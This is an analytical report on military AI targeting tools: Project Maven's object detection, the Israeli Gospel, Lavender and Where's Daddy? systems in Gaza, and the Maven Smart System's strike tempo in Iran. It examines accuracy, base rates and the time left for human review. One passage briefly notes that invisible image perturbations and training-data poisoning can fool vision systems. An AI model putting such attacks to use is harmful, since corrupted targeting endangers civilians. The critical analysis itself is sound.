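The best-known comparison with human analysts comes from Manson's 2024 reporting for Bloomberg. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites an accuracy of about 60% for tanks in good weather and 30% in snow.

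A gap of 24 percentage points is large, but these figures probably reflect missed objects more than false alarms, and an evaluator needs to know about both. The human score also depends on who took the test and how. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, cites three experiments in which people read the same set of handwritten digits, with error rates of 1.51%, 2.37% and 2.5%. Scores on military imagery presumably vary much more, for example between a tired recruit and a specialist in Russian armour.

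The ranking reverses on an easier task. *Overhead MNIST* (2021) tested sorting small satellite images into categories such as planes, helicopters and storage tanks. A lightweight network got 96.4% right and a person about 85%. But somebody had already found and cropped the objects, which is most of the work in a real search. Cropping also removes surroundings that an analyst would use, such as wheel tracks and nearby vehicles. A vendor could truthfully call such a network better than a human, even though it might do much worse than the 18th Airborne Corps's analysts in a real search.

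Manson's book adds evidence that results depend on location. Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told Bateman that the models weren't suited to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. The US team gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The team kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for use in Ukraine.

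More recently, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested a general-purpose vision model on images of vehicles cropped from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, they report that the model named the type of vehicle correctly 81% of the time in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third. They attribute the differences to video quality. They had not trained the model for this task, so a specialised military system might do much better.

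The published figures for Maven are probably out of date, because its developers retrain the models often, and outsiders can't tell how far off the figures are. Pigman reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the 2026 war with Iran, and the Brennan Center says that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. A buyer or legislator with access to classified results should ask for them broken down by weather, terrain and type of object, since the average rate could be 60% while the rate in the conditions that matter is 30%.

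### How detection fails, and what the reviewer sees

Some failures put an obvious mistake on the screen. Others leave nothing to notice.

| Cause | Typical error | What the reviewer sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snow, haze or smoke | Missed vehicles | Fewer boxes, as on a quiet day |
| New terrain or camera angle | Misses and false alarms, sometimes with high scores | Boxes on rocks or trees, obvious only if the image is sharp |
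| Civilian look-alike | False alarm | A plausible vehicle with a plausible label |
| Decoy | False alarm | What appears to be a real weapon |
| Camouflage | Missed vehicle | An empty field |
| Wreck | A destroyed tank marked as a working one, or missed | A tank, perhaps without its turret |

A reviewer who checks only the boxes a detector draws can estimate its precision but not its recall, because missed vehicles have no boxes. To estimate how many vehicles the detector misses, someone has to search a random sample of the images in which it marked nothing. This work is dull and takes up the analyst time that the detector was meant to save, so a force under pressure is likely to skip it.

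Look-alikes are the easiest of these problems to fix, if someone notices them. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes an excavator detector that kept mistaking ground graders, another construction vehicle, for excavators. The developers retrained its classifier with ground graders and other false detections as separate categories, and precision rose from 81% to 91%. The same method should work for telling farm trucks from rocket launchers, but only for the kinds of truck the developers thought to include.

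Decoys are harder to identify because a good inflatable tank has the same outline as a real one, so staff learn almost nothing from a second look at the same photograph. They need different evidence, such as heat from an engine, a radar return, or signs that the vehicle has moved. If an army learns that camouflage nets or a new paint scheme defeat the detector, it can put them on every vehicle, so that occasional misses become systematic.

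Allen warned of two subtler forms of deception. Changes to an image that are invisible to the human eye can make a vision system give the wrong answer, and an attacker who gains access to the training data can corrupt it. An attentive reviewer may catch a tank labeled "bus" but probably won't notice a tank that has no box around it.

### What testing can reveal beforehand

Good tests can measure precision and recall at each threshold, show whether the scores are calibrated, and compare the detector with analysts on the same images. Testers can add increasing amounts of artificial rain, snow or motion blur to find where performance collapses. If the developers of the Air Force program had tested it on near-vertical images before anyone relied on it, they would have found the problem with little effort.

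Alblas and colleagues point out that evaluators have to judge a vision model from a finite set of samples, sometimes without knowing what data the supplier trained it on. To learn more from those samples, they tried software that groups test images by their surroundings and describes each group in words, so that an evaluator can spot patterns in the errors. On photographs of dogs, it picked out distortions that the researchers had added. On military images, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers don't consider the method ready to replace human checking.

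The number of images in a test can also be misleading. The three Ukrainian videos supplied 289 cropped pictures, but frames from one video share a camera, weather and often vehicles. For judging how conditions affect accuracy, the sample size is therefore closer to three than to 289.

Measuring rare errors requires a lot of test imagery. If a detector raises no false alarms over 300 square kilometres, its true rate could still be as high as one per 100 square kilometres, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over the imaginary front, that rate would produce ten false alarms per pass. This calculation assumes the test area resembles the front.

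Training images of military targets are often scarce. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are much harder to get. The US Navy even wiped the hard drives on its P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft after each mission, until Maven's developers persuaded it to share the data. Developers can fill some gaps with artificial images, but these are unlikely to include a trick that the opponent hasn't used yet.

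Testing therefore has to continue after deployment. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The corps ran 90-day cycles of development, exercises and feedback. This is a good arrangement, but it depends on soldiers who can still recognise a correct answer. Missed targets are also easier to identify in an exercise, where the organisers know where they put them, than in a war, where a vehicle that everyone missed may never appear in the records.

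### Less accurate and still superhuman

In a study of how the US Air Force should test AI, the National Academies note that users will judge a system against how they performed before they had it. For Maven, that baseline is a small number of analysts who left a great deal of video unwatched.

If the 2024 figures are accurate and measure the share of objects found, analysts who find 84% of the objects in the footage they watch would have to watch 71% of all the footage to match a detector that finds 60% and covers everything. If analysts also have to confirm the detector's marks, and correctly confirm 84% of the real ones, the detector and analysts together find about 50% of the objects. Analysts working alone would still need to watch 60% of the footage to match that, and in 2017 they watched far less. The detector was therefore worse than an analyst on each image but superhuman in the amount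 of footage it could cover.

Detection software can also be superhuman in speed. Just before one US drone strike, an analyst spotted a shepherd 40 seconds after he had walked into view. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. This is one incident, tested afterwards, and it doesn't show how often the software would raise false alarms on other days. Still, a warning 39 seconds earlier could save a life, and a false alarm in that situation causes only a short delay.

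When the detector searches for targets, a false alarm can do much more harm. CSIS credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed, but people have to spend some of the time saved checking the detector's marks. A force can recover that time by checking fewer marks, but more false alarms will then end up on the target list.

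## Choosing whom and what to attack: the Israeli systems used in Gaza

Reviewers have a much harder time spotting mistakes in software that nominates people as targets than in software that detects objects in images. An analyst who doubts that a detected object is a truck can look at the image. But an image doesn't show whether a man belongs to an armed group, so the software has to infer membership from other data, such as who phones whom.

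The case with the most public evidence is Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240 on October 7, 2023. Most of that evidence comes from two joint investigations by the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, described a system called the Gospel, based on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, described two more, Lavender and Where's Daddy?, based on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The sources spoke anonymously. The Guardian's parallel report from April 2024 isn't independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, according to Fortune (2024).

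### What each system reportedly does

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. These include ordinary military sites such as weapons stores, tunnels, and the homes of suspected militants. They also include "power targets", the army's term for high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army attacks power targets mainly to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas.

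Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war its AI-based "machine" produced 100 in a day. That volume is superhuman, but it doesn't measure how many of the 100 targets were valid.

Lavender rates people. According to Abraham, it gives almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely he or she is to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and believes that it described either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The method is called positive-unlabelled learning:

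1. Staff give the program data on people they already regard as militants.
2. They add data on the general population, whose status nobody has checked.
3. The program finds features that are more common among the known militants and scores everybody else by resemblance.
4. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

Lavender has no group of confirmed civilians to learn from, so it can't easily distinguish militants from people who live or work near them. Abraham's sources said the people it wrongly marked included police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant once owned.

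A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a "target machine" very similar to Lavender, though it doesn't name the system. Its examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Within two months, the war had displaced 1.7 million people inside Gaza, and people who flee change addresses and often phones. If Lavender uses such features, the displacement would have raised people's scores, which would be a severe case of distribution shift.

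Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of marked people and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical details. It also warned that a phone's location is an unreliable guide to its owner's location in a war zone, and that neither phone-mast data nor GPS alone is accurate enough for a precise attack.

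All three are decision-support systems, so a person still decides whether to attack.

### The testimony and the denials

The figures that people quote most often have very different support.

| Reported claim | Who made it | The Israeli military's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers | No such kill list exists |
| About 10% of those marked were not militants | Anonymous officers, citing an internal check | Lavender can't be the sole basis for a target, however accurate it is |
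| Some reviews took about 20 seconds | One anonymous senior officer, "B.", about his own work | An analyst must independently examine every target |
| The army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | Two anonymous officers, who gave different numbers | Staff assess expected civilian harm for each strike |
| Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days | The military itself | Confirmed |

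The military's fullest account is IDF (2024), a statement last updated in October 2026. In it, the military calls it "completely false" that either the Gospel or Lavender selects targets autonomously. According to the statement, the Gospel suggests buildings and other objects that an analyst might research. Lavender is a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. An analyst has to examine the evidence behind a suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer has to approve the target, before an operational commander decides whether to strike. In the military's view, the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

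Much of the IDF statement could be true alongside the officers' testimony, since it mostly describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible and says the real issue is whether anyone properly vets a target after the software's initial assessment. The military also denies that the software chooses targets without officers, but the investigations didn't quite allege that. They reported that officers treated Lavender's output almost as an order.

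Two of the contradictions are harder to explain away. The officers describe a fixed limit on civilian deaths that applied to every junior suspect, but the IDF says in its statement that its procedures don't allow strikes by category. The officers also describe a program that scores people, while the military describes a database. The public record supports the officers on this second point. In the 2023 lecture, the head of data science said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and a threshold serves no purpose in a plain database. He added that people make the final decisions. He may have been talking about a different tool.

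The dates in the testimony are hard to reconcile. Abraham's sources said that the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, while another said that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking systems some weeks later. The officers may have worked in different units at different times, which is also a reason not to treat B.'s 20 seconds as the average review time.

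More witnesses have since come forward in *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor that opened at the Venice film festival in September 2026. Its title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. The film draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). That many witnesses make it less likely that a few disgruntled officers made the story up. But Abraham also reported both original investigations, and some of the 24 may be the same people. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reported that Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* carried an interview on how the army uses AI to assess and reduce civilian harm.

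### What "90% accurate" means

According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved wholesale use of the lists. Other accounts called this a 10% error rate. That phrase could also mean that the program misclassifies 10% of all people, which would be far worse.

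The table assumes that 35,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were militants. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000, and the other 5,000 is an invented allowance for Islamic Jihad. The right-hand column assumes that the program marks 90% of militants and correctly leaves out 90% of everyone else.

| | 90% of marked people are militants | 90% of all people are classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
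| People marked | 37,000 | 258,000 |
| Militants marked | 33,300 | 31,500 |
| Other people marked | 3,700 | 226,500 |
| Precision | 90% | 12% |
| Accuracy over the whole population | 99.8% | 90% |

The 12% comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that a marked person is a militant. The base rate is 35,000 / 2,300,000, or about 0.0152, so

P(militant | marked) = (0.9 × 0.0152) / (0.9 × 0.0152 + 0.1 × 0.9848) ≈ 0.12

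About seven in every eight marked people would be civilians. Searching only among men, assumed to number 550,000, would raise precision to about 38%, so most of the people marked would still be civilians.

The 90% figure is almost certainly precision, because the staff sampled people whom Lavender had already marked. A system with 12% precision would have failed that check badly and produced a list about seven times as long as the reported one. The base rate alone therefore doesn't show that most people on the list were civilians.

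Even at 90% precision, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people wrongly marked to be killed. A sample of 300 would give a margin of error of only about 3.5 percentage points, but there are good reasons other than sample size to think that precision on the full list was lower.

The bigger problem is that the 90% and 37,000 figures are hard to reconcile. Together they imply 33,300 real militants on the list, which is 95% of the assumed total and more than Israel's estimate for the whole of Hamas. Lavender would have had to find nearly every militant in Gaza, although B. said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior ones before the war. B. also said that 37,000 was the peak and the number kept changing with "where you set the bar". So the staff may well have checked a shorter, stricter list.

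Suppose, with invented numbers, that they sampled from a list of 20,000 people, of whom 18,000, or 90%, were militants. Officers then lower the cut-off and add 17,000 people, half of them militants. Precision on the whole list falls to 72%, so the 90% figure from the original check no longer describes it.

The result also depends on who counts as Hamas. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted the identification of a civil defence worker as correct.

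A strike can go wrong even when the person on the list is a militant. One source described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were inside. If 90% of marked people are militants, and we assume that 80% of those are at home when the bomb falls, 72% of strikes hit a militant.

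The reported review could have caught few of these errors. B. said he spent his 20 seconds checking that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. That check would catch a militant's wife using his phone, but would miss his brother or son using it. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a militant had given to a son, an older brother or another man.

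A longer review would have needed many more people. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, but at an hour per name, 20 people working 12-hour days would need five months. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that software which nominates targets can let people hand over the moral and legal work of choosing who dies, even if a person still formally decides. Experiments on automation bias test how readily people do this, but B.'s account doesn't depend on bias, because he said the protocol required only the check on sex.

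### What the officers and commanders chose

Lavender produces a ranking, and people decided how far down it to go. "In a day without targets", B. told Abraham, "we attacked at a lower threshold." He described superiors shouting for more targets. Another officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

People also decided who counted as a target. In earlier wars, according to the same sources, senior commanders were the only people the army bombed in their homes, and only after a long process of checking each one. After October 7, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. Staff couldn't investigate tens of thousands of people one by one, which created the demand for Lavender.

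Humans also set the collateral damage threshold, and they changed it over time. One source said a strike on a junior militant could kill up to 20 civilians, and another said up to 15. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, which made attacks "really difficult", and later rose again. Sources said the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in strikes on some senior commanders. By comparison, Peter Gersten, a US general in the campaign against Islamic State, said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. He had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

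Sources told Abraham that the army preferred to strike junior suspects at home because they were easier to find there, even though no military activity took place in most of these homes. Three officers said staff used only unguided bombs against such suspects, to save the expensive guided ones. An unguided bomb usually destroyed the whole house. The military says it directs attacks only at military targets, and that Hamas hides its fighters and weapons among civilians. The sources agreed that Hamas does this, but said it didn't explain the strikes on family homes.

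These choices can matter more than the software's accuracy. One officer, "A.", described a strike on a house with one militant and ten civilians in it. If 100 such strikes each killed the marked person and ten others, and 90% of the marked people were militants, the strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. Perfect software would prevent ten of the strikes and 110 (11%) of the civilian deaths. A limit of five civilians per strike, with an accurate count of the people in each house, would prevent all 100 strikes.

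The army often lacked an accurate count of the people in a house. Sources said a program took the number registered there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents counted as five. It would then meet a limit of five even if all ten were still there, or if two more families had moved in. In earlier wars the army had watched houses to check the number, but officers said it stopped to save time. Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be related data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, with population figures for 620 blocks that matched a ten-year-old census. It could not confirm what the data was for.

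The army also reportedly stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior suspects and whether the target was among them. Without those checks, it could not know whether Lavender was still right 90% of the time. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use, though it says machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate.

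Some people reject a sharp line between the software and the policy. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, treats the harm as part of Lavender's design. This is partly right, because choosing the training data is both a technical decision and a decision about who counts as an enemy. But the military could have used the same software and made different decisions about the limit of 15 or 20 deaths, the bombs and the strikes on homes.

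### Whether AI raised the death toll

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argued in a Washington Post investigation (reprinted by the NZ Herald) that faster targeting, doubtful accuracy and a looser limit on civilian deaths together produced "a higher death count than was previously imagined in war". The Israeli military told the Post that the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

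Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the intention to kill on a massive scale came first and AI supplied the means. His best evidence is a conversation that the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth reported. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told the cabinet that Israel had hit 1,500 targets from the air. Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, asked why not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army didn't have that many approved targets.

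The pace of earlier wars supports the idea of a bottleneck. The daily rates below are calculated from totals that +972 Magazine gives.

| War or period | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 5 days | 2,687 | 5 | 537 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

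Intelligence sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force, attacking 100 to 200 targets a day, ran out of targets with military value after ten days to three weeks. In 2023 it attacked more than 400 a day for five weeks.

But the highest rate came at the start, before the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists wholesale. Half of the targets in the first five days were power targets, and attacking a tower block doesn't require a score for anyone inside it. According to the same newspaper account, Netanyahu replied to Halevi, "I don't care about targets", and then ordered him to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed just as heavily without lists. The Gospel could still have mattered in those first days, because the army had been using it to build a stock of targets since at least 2021.

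Strikes on family homes also predate the current systems. In 2014 such strikes killed 606 people, about a quarter of that war's civilian dead, and an Associated Press investigation found that about 89% of those killed in them were unarmed. The strikes reached a new scale in 2023. According to UN figures that Abraham cites, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, came from 1,340 families.

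The New York Times' *What War by A.I. Actually Looks Like* (2024) argues that Lavender wasn't malfunctioning and that its use reflected the Israeli military's war aims. The early casualty figures are consistent with that argument. By late November 2023 about 15,000 Palestinians had died, and the army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants. By those figures at least 80% of the dead were not militants, although some dead fighters were probably still under the rubble. That share is too large to be explained by a classifier that was wrong 10% of the time, but policies that accepted many civilian deaths for each militant can explain it.

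AI and the army's targeting policy probably made each other deadlier. Without software, the army could hardly have found and tracked thousands of junior suspects it hadn't been following, so it would probably have struck fewer of their homes. A longer list of suspects would have led to far fewer deaths if the army hadn't also decided to kill junior suspects along with their families. This is a fairly strong case that AI added to the deaths in family homes in the autumn of 2023.

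The case is weaker for the war as a whole. According to Ben Daniel, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000. About four-fifths of those deaths were recorded after the November 2023 truce. Abraham's sources said in April 2024 that the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure and partly because most homes were already damaged or destroyed. By July 2025 a UN satellite analysis had counted about 193,000 damaged or destroyed buildings, 78% of all structures in Gaza. Ground fighting and other bombing also contributed to these totals, and no public source divides them by how the army chose its targets.

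A firmer answer would require the army's own strike records, showing which tool, if any, nominated each target, how many people the staff expected to kill, and how many died. Testing the military's claim that its tools reduced civilian harm would require the same records. That claim could be true of the average strike even if total civilian harm rose because there were more strikes.

### Commercial AI and later use

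In June 2025 the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories reported that Israel had developed Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? to process data and generate lists of targets. According to *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), the rapporteur also named companies whose services facilitate Israel's actions in Gaza, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Palantir. This is a weaker claim than that any of them ran one of the three systems, because an army can use commercial cloud storage for payroll, intercepted calls or both.

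Documents obtained by the Washington Post show that in November 2024 a Google employee requested access to Gemini, the company's large language model, for the Israeli military, Common Dreams reported. According to the report, the military wanted to build its own assistant for processing documents and audio. The request doesn't show what the army did with Gemini. But an assistant that summarises intercepted calls could influence who becomes a suspect without scoring anyone, and an auditor who looked only at Lavender would miss that influence.

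The Israeli army publicly defends the tools, but the Post's investigation also revealed a debate among senior Israeli officers, according to The Jerusalem Post. They disagreed about the quality of AI-derived intelligence, whether staff examined the AI's recommendations closely enough, and whether the focus on AI had weakened the army's other intelligence skills.

The army has since extended its use of AI and shared data to other fronts. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, from March 2026, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the army's Matzpen data unit, described a system that gave headquarters, pilots, ships and soldiers the same data during the campaign in Iran and Lebanon. Sharing data should reduce confusion between units. But if someone wrongly records a house as a militant's home, everyone from headquarters to the pilot sees the same mistake, so their agreement is not evidence that the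 record is correct.

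## Shortening the time from detection to strike: the Maven Smart System

Once a target is on a list, staff still have to confirm it, choose a weapon, get approval and send the order. The US military's main tool for speeding up this work is the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that displays Project Maven's detections. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and a Pentagon official put the number at over 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

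### From a yellow box to a strike

Suppose the army hunting truck-mounted rocket launchers has this software. CSIS, drawing partly on the Pentagon's public demonstrations, describes a sequence that would run roughly like this:

1. The platform puts many data feeds on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, and the number has since grown. Feeds can include drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and the map also shows friendly forces.
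2. A detection program finds the truck in live video, and a yellow box appears around it on the analyst's screen.
3. The analyst confirms or rejects the label.
4. A user selects the truck, and an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or launchers that could hit it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The request goes up the chain of command in the same software, and the order goes out.
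6. Staff watch the result through the same feeds and store the damage assessment.

The gain comes from doing these existing steps in one place. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to work across "eight or nine systems" and moved detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said analysts once spent 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. A single platform can also prevent some errors, such as coordinates mistyped when copied by hand.

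Other delays remain. A lawyer still has to consider whether the strike is lawful, someone has to estimate civilian harm, and someone should check that the target still matches its description in the file. The times below are invented, but they illustrate how speeding up the other steps affects these checks.

| Step | Separate systems | One platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the truck in the video | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
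| Collect other data about it | 40 | 3 |
| Confirm what it is | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the details across and find a free aircraft | 25 | 1 |
| Legal review and estimate of civilian harm | 15 | 15 |
| Commander's decision | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 minutes | 30 minutes |

Sensor-to-shooter time falls by 70%, from 100 minutes to 30, but the three steps that depend on judgment still take 25 minutes. Their share of the total rises from a quarter to five-sixths. If a commander then wants the whole process done in ten minutes because launchers drive away, staff have to do 25 minutes of checking in five, because the other steps still take five.

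The ranking in step 4 also influences the choice. If the fastest option appears at the top, a busy user may not ask whether a slower aircraft with a smaller bomb would endanger fewer people. A reviewer should find out the default order and who set it.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence for the platform's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It started as a tabletop exercise in 2020 and now takes place three times a year, according to the Department of War. Participants start with simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets. They rehearse the whole process, including ruling out unlawful targets.

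Probasco, in a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven performed as well as the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people consider it the most efficient in US military history.

The result is impressive, but the study doesn't report either cell's speed or accuracy. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, with real civilians and an enemy trying to hide. And the 20 people relied on a lot of outside work, since at least 21 software and AI companies contributed to the platform. A hundredfold reduction in staff is therefore probably too high an estimate for a real campaign, though even a tenfold reduction would be large.

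Probasco studied how the army and the companies built the system. The study leaves out details of the software and its use because the military still operates the system. It does report that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling, which is one encouraging sign about human checking. Those soldiers had the companies' engineers working beside them. It would be hard to give 100,000 users the same support, and someone who has only seen the finished product may not know when to distrust it.

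The corps got faster after the first exercises, and in August 2024 C4ISRNET reported that it could pass a target in under a minute. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough to dismiss an obvious farm truck, but it is very little time to decide to attack a house.

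### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. The US struck 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 2,000 in the first four days. By April 8, it had struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to White House figures cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). That is an average of about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

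Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, compared the opening of the war with earlier campaigns in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). The table uses Airwars' totals.

| Campaign | Attacker | Targets | Period | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran, 2026 | US and Israel | about 4,000 | first 100 hours | about 1,000 |
| Lebanon, 2024 | Israel | 1,600 | first 24 hours | 1,600 |
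| Gaza, 2023 | Israel | 11,000 | 23 days | 478 |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| Yemen, 2025 | US | over 1,000 | 52 days | about 19 |
| Islamic State, from 2014 | US-led coalition | just over 3,000 | six months | about 16 |

These comparisons are rough. Airwars points out that militaries have no common reporting standard, that they may report targets, strikes or bombs, and that one target may take several strikes. An air force could count an airfield as one target or every hangar separately.

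### How much of the pace came from software

CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The tenfold figure makes more sense if it refers to how many targets a given staff can prepare, rather than how many the US military can strike. A previous limit of about 100 targets struck a day is hard to believe, because the 1991 Gulf War opened with attacks on 150 separate targets. The US military also described the first day in Iran as roughly double the scale of firepower of the first day in Iraq in 2003. Firepower isn't the same as the number of targets, but a doubling over 23 years is a much smaller increase for software to have caused than a tenfold one.

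Yemen is a useful test because Central Command, whose area included it, already had Maven in 2024. The United States still averaged only about 19 targets a day there in 2025. Israel likewise went from 478 targets a day in Gaza to 75 a day in its June 2025 campaign against Iran, although it still had its software. The pace is limited by the number of known targets, the distance, the supply of aircraft and bombs, and the government's orders, and faster software doesn't ease most of these limits.

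The drop after the first day also suggests that the opening strikes drew on targets that staff had prepared before the war. Israel's rate in Lebanon fell even more sharply, from 1,600 on the first day to 280 later that week. Many of the American targets in Iran were command posts, air defences and factories, and staff can locate most factories months before a war.

Software probably helped more with sustaining the pace. Klare writes that after an attack, Maven can go through damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. To strike 325 targets a day for five weeks, a force has to keep finding new targets and deciding which old ones to hit again, which used to require a very large staff. Maven probably allowed a much smaller staff to reach the first day's tempo. RUSI calls that tempo unachievable by humans alone, which seems too strong given that the 2003 cell reached a high pace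 with 2,000 people.

The Pentagon hasn't published enough for outsiders to settle the question. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear how and how much the military was using Maven and other AI tools. The title of NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* suggests that members of Congress knew little more. The most useful records would show when staff first nominated each target and how long each later step took. If most of the first 1,000 targets were already on file in January, the software did little to find them.

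### How long people have to check

At 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, 20 people on duty at all times can give each target about 29 minutes of one person's time. In general, *N* people on duty and *T* targets a day allow 1,440 × *N* / *T* minutes per target.

Even 29 minutes is optimistic. If the cell has 20 people in total and they work 12-hour shifts, only ten are on duty at a time and the figure falls to about 14 minutes. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all have to look at each target, each of them gets less than ten of the 29 minutes. If one officer has to approve every target, that officer has only 86 seconds for each, even working without breaks or sleep.

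The next table turns the formula around and shows how many people a force needs for longer checks.

| Checking time per target | On duty at 340 targets a day | On duty at 1,000 targets a day | Total staff at 1,000 a day, in 12-hour shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 minutes | 7 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 hour | 15 | 42 | 84 |
| 4 hours | 57 | 167 | 334 |
| 8 hours | 114 | 334 | 668 |
| 24 hours | 340 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

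The last row has about as many people as the 2003 targeting cell. A force that adopted Maven and kept that many staff could therefore spend 24 person-hours on each target, even at 1,000 targets a day. Four person-hours per target would take 334 people, which is few for a military that has given the software to more than 100,000. If checks at this pace are short, that is largely because of how many people the military chooses to assign to them.

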